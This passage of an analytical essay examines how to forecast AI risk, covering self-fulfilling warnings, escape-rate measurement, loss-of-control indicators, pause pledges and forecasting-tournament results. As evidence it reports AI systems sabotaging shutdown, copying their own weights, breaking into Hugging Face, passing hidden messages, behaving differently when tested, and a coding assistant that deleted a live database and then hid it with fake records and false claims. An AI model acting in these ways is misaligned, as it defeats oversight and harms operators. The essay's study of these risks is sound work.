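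The response also caused problems the following month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a string of failures between 11 and 17 November at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause.

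The NSA's outage, however, does seem to have resulted from a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to come back up after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

The outage makes the PHP alert self-fulfilling if the forecast was that the PHP flaws would disrupt government systems, but not if it was that hackers would exploit PHP to break into them. Even in the first case, the disruption happened only because staff were trying to prevent something worse.

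Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners because so many people rely on their software, and their outages made the news for the same reason. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were all early partners, but that is weak evidence of a larger pattern.

Hurried patching can still be the right choice. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers. Patching them all tonight would break 20, while testing the patch for two weeks first would reduce that to two, so hurrying causes 18 extra outages. Assuming a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage, hurrying is worthwhile if it prevents at least two break-ins. But the record will show the outages and not the break-ins that were prevented, so it will tend to make hurrying look like a mistake.

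Public reaction can add to the disruption. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the November outages set off panic buying. Shoppers who fear a shortage can cause one even when supplies are normal.

### Reading a quiet period

AI companies also changed their behaviour after their agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, says the companies moved quickly to contain their agents, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. If the companies detect few escapes in the next year, the models may have become safer, the new barriers may be holding, or some escapes may be going unnoticed.

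Suppose AI agents try to escape their test environments 100 times in one year, and 10% of the attempts succeed. The next year, better barriers cut the success rate to 1%, but new models try 500 times. Escapes fall from ten to five even though attempts have increased. People outside the companies would see that increase only if the companies reported blocked attempts as well as escapes. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test, so measuring their behaviour may change it.

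### Partial remedies

Forecasters could record both the risk if people act and the risk if they don't. In the opening example, these would be 10% and 40%. The authorities would learn how much their action is expected to reduce the risk, which they need to know before deciding whether it is worthwhile.

Afterwards, an auditor would score only the forecast for what the authorities actually did. If they acted in all ten cases and there was one incident, the 10% forecasts would look good, and the system would no longer be penalized for helping to prevent the other three. But the outcomes couldn't test the 40% forecasts, so the forecaster could have written 80% instead and received the same score.

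Testing both numbers requires some cases in which nobody acted. Suppose one incident followed the ten warnings that the authorities acted on, and four followed the ten they ignored. This matches the forecasts, but if action made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of acting would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. With 40 cases in each group and the same rates, that probability would fall well below 1%.

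The two groups would also have to be similar. Authorities usually act where they think the danger is greatest, so the cases they ignore are probably safer to begin with. Comparing the two would then make action look less effective than it is.

Registering forecasts in advance would stop people from later misstating what was predicted. Each forecast should define the event, the deadline and what counts as acting on the warning. For example, Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could have forecast 250 for the second half if maintainers took no more than 90 days to fix most of the flaws it reported, and 400 if they took longer. If maintainers met that deadline and the count was 240, the first forecast would be close and the second would be untested. But the record would prevent Anthropic from claiming it had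 expected 1,000, or a critic from claiming that Anthropic had expected no increase.

A forecaster can also register a forecast privately. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which can't affect the outcome. To prove later that a private forecast is genuine, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered the text. Anthropic did this in April for details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Auditors could score a private forecast without worrying that it had influenced events, but it would warn nobody, so it is suitable only when keeping quiet would do no harm.

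The third remedy is to compare places or periods with different responses. Project Glasswing may allow this because organisations joined at different times. About 50 had access from early April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Suppose break-ins at the first group fell from 20 a month before April to 12 a month in April and May, while those at the second group fell from 60 to 54. If the first group's break-ins would also have fallen by roughly 10% without access, it would have had 18 a month, so early access prevented about six a month.

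That estimate could be wrong in either direction. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, both groups benefit, so the estimate understates the value of early access. If attackers switch from well-defended targets to easier ones, it overstates that value. Anthropic also chose who went first, and the two groups may have fared differently even without early access. In a future programme, Anthropic could choose a set of equally important organisations and draw lots to decide the order.

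The comparison also becomes harder as access spreads. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for its most capable models, so fewer organisations remain without them. Even a perfectly randomised comparison would measure only the advantage of getting access early, not whether the programme prevented an attack that would have hit both groups at once.

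## Structural indicators compared with point forecasts

Officials who want warning of an AI catastrophe can watch for signs of danger, such as agents that disable their own shutdown scripts, or ask forecasters for a probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Such signs are easy to observe, but it is hard to tell from them how likely a catastrophe is. A forecast gives that likelihood directly, though its accuracy is hard to check.

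### What makes a sign worth watching

A warning sign is useful only if it is present in some cases and absent in others. It also has to change early enough for someone to act. Finally, it has to be more common before a catastrophe than at other times, or observing it gives no reason to raise the estimated probability of one.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | catastrophe) / P(sign | no catastrophe)

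Suppose 1% of cases lead to a catastrophe. A sign appears in half of those cases and in a tenth of the rest, so it is five times as likely to appear before a catastrophe as otherwise. Among 10,000 cases, 100 lead to a catastrophe and 50 of these show the sign, but so do 990 of the other 9,900. When the sign appears, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore 50 in 1,040, or about 5%. The table compares this sign with two others.

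| Share showing the sign when a catastrophe follows | Share showing it when none follows | Chance of catastrophe if it appears | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 1% | (always appears) |
| 5% | 0.1% | 34% | 0.95% |

The sign in the middle row is present everywhere, so seeing it provides no information. The sign in the bottom row is very informative when it appears, but it would appear before only one catastrophe in 20.

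A second sign as strong as the one in the top row would raise the probability from 5% to about 20%, provided the two are independent. If the two always appear together, the probability stays at 5%. Many signs of trouble in AI probably overlap, since a model that pursues hidden goals will usually have to deceive someone.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst kind of loss of control should make it a national security priority. One warning sign that raises the odds fivefold would bring someone who starts at 1% almost to 5%, but someone who starts at 0.1% to only 0.5%. People who watch for warning signs therefore still need a starting probability.

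### Indicators that classify conflicts but don't predict their size

Conflict researchers have enough past cases to measure how informative their indicators are. In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested 22 indicators on Africa. They used ACLED, a database of about a million conflict events, and divided the continent into cells roughly 66 kilometres across and time into 30-day periods. They linked neighbouring cells when violence in one helped to predict violence in the other, and used these links to join the events into 5,659 chains of related violence, such as the Boko Haram insurgency.

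They then rated the conditions around each chain as low, middling or high on the 22 indicators, which cover climate, the economy, geography, infrastructure, population and demographic make-up. An algorithm that looks for groups of similar cases found three types of conflict:

- Major unrest spreads through densely populated areas with good infrastructure, often crosses borders and can last for decades.
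- Local conflicts usually stay within one country and last from a few months to a year.
- Sporadic and spillover events are small and brief, and often happen in poor, thinly populated areas.

The same three types appeared when the researchers changed the cell size or set the algorithm to produce more groups, but not when they shuffled the data.

Across all the chains, a conflict's type barely predicted how bad it became, although these descriptions suggest that it should. Knowing the type removed less than 0.1 of the roughly 1.3 bits of uncertainty about deaths, duration or area. For comparison, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a clue that removed 0.1 bits would let someone call it correctly about 68% of the time. Kushwaha and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict size directly from the indicators. Training it separately for each type usually made it less accurate,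 perhaps partly because each version had fewer cases to learn from. They think better predictions will probably require new indicators, because the common ones contain little information about size.

Every chain in the study was violent, so the results don't show whether the same indicators can separate violent places from peaceful ones, which is the main use of structural scores.

Investigators might sort AI incidents neatly into deception, manipulation and other types without learning which type will do the most damage.

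### Ranking risks with few developers and one world

An aid agency that can afford to prepare for war in only ten countries can use a ranking of countries by risk, even if nobody knows the exact probability of war in any of them. A ranking of five leading AI developers is much less useful, because a regulator could inspect all five.

Forecasters of a catastrophe that would affect everyone can compare the world only with its own past, which is a poor comparison because so much about AI keeps growing. A government might track 20 indicators, including computing power, the number of agents in use and the share of software that AI writes, and find that all 20 rise every year. If a catastrophe happened in 2031, all 20 would be at record highs, but they would also have been at record highs in 2029 and 2030, when no catastrophe happened, so the highs would not have distinguished 2031 from the years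 before it.

There is more variation within companies. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation in July 2026, nine of the ten runs that went wrong used the same model. A bank with 400 AI agents and time to audit only 20 could rank them by how much money they can move and how quickly staff can stop them. The bank would have to assume that these conditions matter, which is reasonable, and it could later check whether the highest-ranked agents caused more trouble.

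Countries also remain a useful unit for assessing AI-driven instability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that countries with weak institutions are less likely to notice when AI fails. An AI system that distributes aid might learn to favour people who are quick to reach, and perhaps nobody would check on the others. A ranking based on reported incidents would put such countries among the safest, so a structural score should include how well a country can detect failures.

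### Seven indicators, all of them already observed

The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 framework lists seven indicators of loss of control. The examples in the table come from the 11 cases that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe.

| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to comply | Models behaved better when they recognised a test |
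| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were easy to manipulate |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Gaining access or permissions beyond set limits | None of the 11 cases has this label |
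| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal after training | An agent in a video game ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin it should have collected |
| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | Models trained for safety may become less safe with repeated use and feedback |

According to the framework, all seven have already appeared. The evidence was weakest for unauthorised resource acquisition, although in one experiment models copied their own weights to outside servers. OpenAI's agents provided conclusive evidence of such acquisition that summer when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

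A checklist that records only whether AI systems have ever shown these behaviours is now useless as a warning, because every item is ticked and will stay ticked. The labels are also very broad. Goal misgeneralisation covers both the video-game agent and coding assistants that write insecure software, though only the assistants could expose a company to hackers.

The frequency of a behaviour still varies with the model and its instructions. In Palisade Research's shutdown trials, some models sabotaged shutdown less often when told more clearly that it took priority. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking deceived people less than o3. A company can measure such rates before it releases a model, which leaves time to act. However, these examples don't show that models with higher rates in tests cause serious incidents more often. Researchers could check this by recording each new model's rate on a fixed set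 of tests and comparing it with the number of serious incidents per million runs after release.

A falling rate might only mean that models have become better at spotting tests, since OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models misbehave less when they know someone is evaluating them.

The framework measures severity with warning levels, which in the February version run from a baseline of 0 to Level 5, where people can no longer correct the system and the harm is widespread. It is difficult to decide which level an event belongs to. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident in a real product, this fits Level 2. But it also involved three or more indicators,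 strategic concealment, and measurable harm, which are all part of the description of Level 4. It lacked only the "widespread" incidents that Level 4 also mentions, and the framework has no rule for how many of these conditions an event must meet.

The incidents of summer 2026 are just as hard to classify, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test but the company they attacked was real. The institute chose Level 2, although someone could argue for Level 3 based on the similar failures at three organisations.

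More use of AI can also raise the level, even if each run is as safe as before. A clearer scale would set thresholds for both the number of incidents and their rate, such as outside intrusions by agents from at least three companies within 90 days.

### Signs that come too late, or that nobody counts

The institute's working group expects people to lose control gradually, which would give the levels time to rise. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, show that researchers disagree about this. Some expect an "accumulative" loss of control, in which small failures build up until one more causes the loss. Others fear a "decisive" one, in which an AI system takes over quickly and openly. The world might then go from Level 2 to Level 5 in a day, too fast for monthly monitoring to give any warning.

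Even an early sign may not help. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages 60 days before they broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders who could have acted on this didn't understand it.

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. All seven of the institute's indicators describe what AI systems do, so they could miss the passive kind. For example, a company's staff might review 40% of its agents' important actions in January but only 5% in December. Even if the agents had behaved perfectly all year, the staff would by then be much less likely to notice any misbehavior.

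The share of AI agents' actions that people review is a structural indicator in the same sense as poverty or political exclusion. It differs between companies and usually changes before anything goes wrong. The time staff need to stop every agent and the number of essential services that could not run without AI are also structural indicators. Companies could measure all three without knowing whether their models were scheming.

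### Thresholds and the promise to pause

AI companies also use capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for extra precautions. A company might, for example, require stronger security for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Google DeepMind updated its framework that September to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

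Capability thresholds can give early warning because a model must be able to do something dangerous before actually doing it. They become less informative once every leading model has passed them. Their main advantage over other signs is that a company can decide in advance how to respond when a model crosses one.

That advantage depends on the company keeping its promise. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic can still pause, but outsiders can no longer treat its thresholds as promises to do so.

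When a model crosses a threshold, it is a worse sign if the developer hasn't pledged to pause, even if the model is the same. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe after the crossing is 1% if the developer pauses and 5% if it continues. If a pledge makes a pause 80% likely, the overall chance is 1.8%. Without the pledge, a pause might be only 20% likely, and the overall chance would be 4.2%.

The usual argument against pausing alone is that competitors would carry on. If they would soon reach the same ability, a pause by one company might reduce the risk only from 5% to 4.5%. The overall chance would then be 4.6% with the pledge and 4.9% without it, so dropping the pledge would matter little. This is also a reason to agree on thresholds that apply to all the leading companies. A company can withdraw a trigger it set for itself, and it will be most tempted to do so when competition is fierce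 and a pause would set it back most.

Companies can also take less disruptive steps than a pause, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that forecasters who expected governments to restrict AI releases soon thought this decision showed that models had become dangerous enough to warrant restrictions. Those who expected later restrictions argued that governments have less reason to act when companies restrain themselves.

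### How the forecasts from 2022 turned out

The extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise come from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also included short-term questions. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

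| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But the same rapid progress in language models drove all four, so treating them as one result is safer, and that would favour the experts by between two to one and four to one.

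Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For example, the experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

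Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it didn't beat the trend forecast.

The accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. An official therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whether to believe the people who expect a catastrophe or those who don't.

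Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes a survey after the tournament that helps to test whether the superforecasters' estimates of extinction were too low because they had underestimated AI so badly. Among respondents, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. Faster progress would make both groups more worried, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

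### The 2026 panels

Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026.

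The experts gave a solution a 60% chance and it happened, so the forecast was not wrong. But if they had thought a solution was equally likely at any time up to 2040, they would have given it only about a 6% chance by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows that the survey also asked about 2027 and 2030. Asking about several dates is more useful than asking about one because readers can then check whether forecasters were wrong about the event or only about its timing.

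In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so part of the forecasters' mistake was misjudging how soon METR would publish a measurement.

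The next survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table compares the median answers with those from 2022, when a different group answered a similar question.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
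| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The 2026 experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050, and about 12 times as likely by 2030. Their long-term forecasts for rapid progress were no higher than the ones experts made in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

The institute describes its slow scenario as one in which AI is only a capable assistant, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) argues that an earlier version already assumed something close to artificial general intelligence by 2030. If so, the comparison may understate how much the risk depends on how fast AI progresses.

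Exact wording can also make a good forecast look wrong. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who had correctly expected the government to intervene in June would have been marked wrong under this wording.

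### The search for a sign that would settle the argument

In a 2023 study published in 2024, the institute tried to combine the two tools by asking 22 people, some concerned and some sceptical, to look for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. For a typical pair of one concerned person and one sceptic, the answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

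This is partly because a question changes people's estimates only if they are unsure of the answer and the answer would affect what they think. The sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk about tenfold if an evaluator had found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, but they thought this very unlikely. Learning whether it had happened would therefore have changed their estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points on average.

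The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that concerned participants mostly chose questions about AI safety research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Questions about progress in AI's abilities, which dominates public discussion, were seldom strong ones for either group. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might therefore have changed their views of how fast AI was improving without much changing their estimates of the danger.

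For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that a few respected people may have to find a sign convincing before anyone else does.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest because the participants gave them shortly after the release of GPT-4, when few people had seen an AI agent do anything useful. If the institute asked the same 22 people again, it could learn whether the incidents of summer 2026 narrowed the gap more than the participants had expected any single event to.

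### Which decisions each tool can support

Officials have to make several kinds of decision, and these don't all require the same information.

| Decision | Information needed | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI deployments to inspect first | An order of risk | Structural indicators |
| When to restrict or stop a model | A measurable limit, agreed in advance | Capability threshold |
| How much to spend on a precaution | A probability and the size of the loss | Point forecast |
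| When to start preparing | A range of possible dates | Several forecasts with different dates |

Forecasts are most useful for spending decisions when people who disagree about the odds would still choose the same option. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event costs $100 billion, a programme that cut its chance by a tenth would save an average of $3.5 billion by the public's estimate and $7 billion by the superforecasters'. At a price of $1 billion, the programme would be worth funding by all three groups' estimates. At $5 billion, it would cost more than it saves by the public's estimate. This calculation doesn't adjust for money saved decades from now being worth less today.

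The same method fails for the largest risks. By the end of the 2023 study, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The value of a precaution would differ by a factor of about 170 between these estimates, so a government could justify very different budgets depending on which group it relied on.

People may still agree on priorities. Hadshar reports that the 2022 participants were asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite disagreeing widely about the size of the risk. They may have thought that work on AI was more underfunded than work on the other threats.

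The median forecast is often the wrong one to use for preparation. If AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 but gives a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. An agency that needs five years to prepare would start in 2045 if it planned for 2050, and in 2034 if it planned for 2039. The earlier start is safer because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

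Forecasters can also attach probabilities to signs instead of dates. They could estimate a company's chance of having a serious incident in the next year if the world is at Level 2 on the institute's scale, and again if it is at Level 3. Answers of 10% and 12% would mean that the levels hardly matter, while 10% and 40% would justify preparing a response for when the level rises. These estimates would take years to check because there are only a few companies, but they would at least show what the scale's users think it means.

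A study of biological risk shows why watching for a threshold can work better than predicting a date. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that biosecurity experts and top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but AI reached it in early 2025. A government that had planned around the expected date would have been about five years late, but it could have acted as soon as the test results came in if it had decided in advance what to do when AI crossed the threshold.
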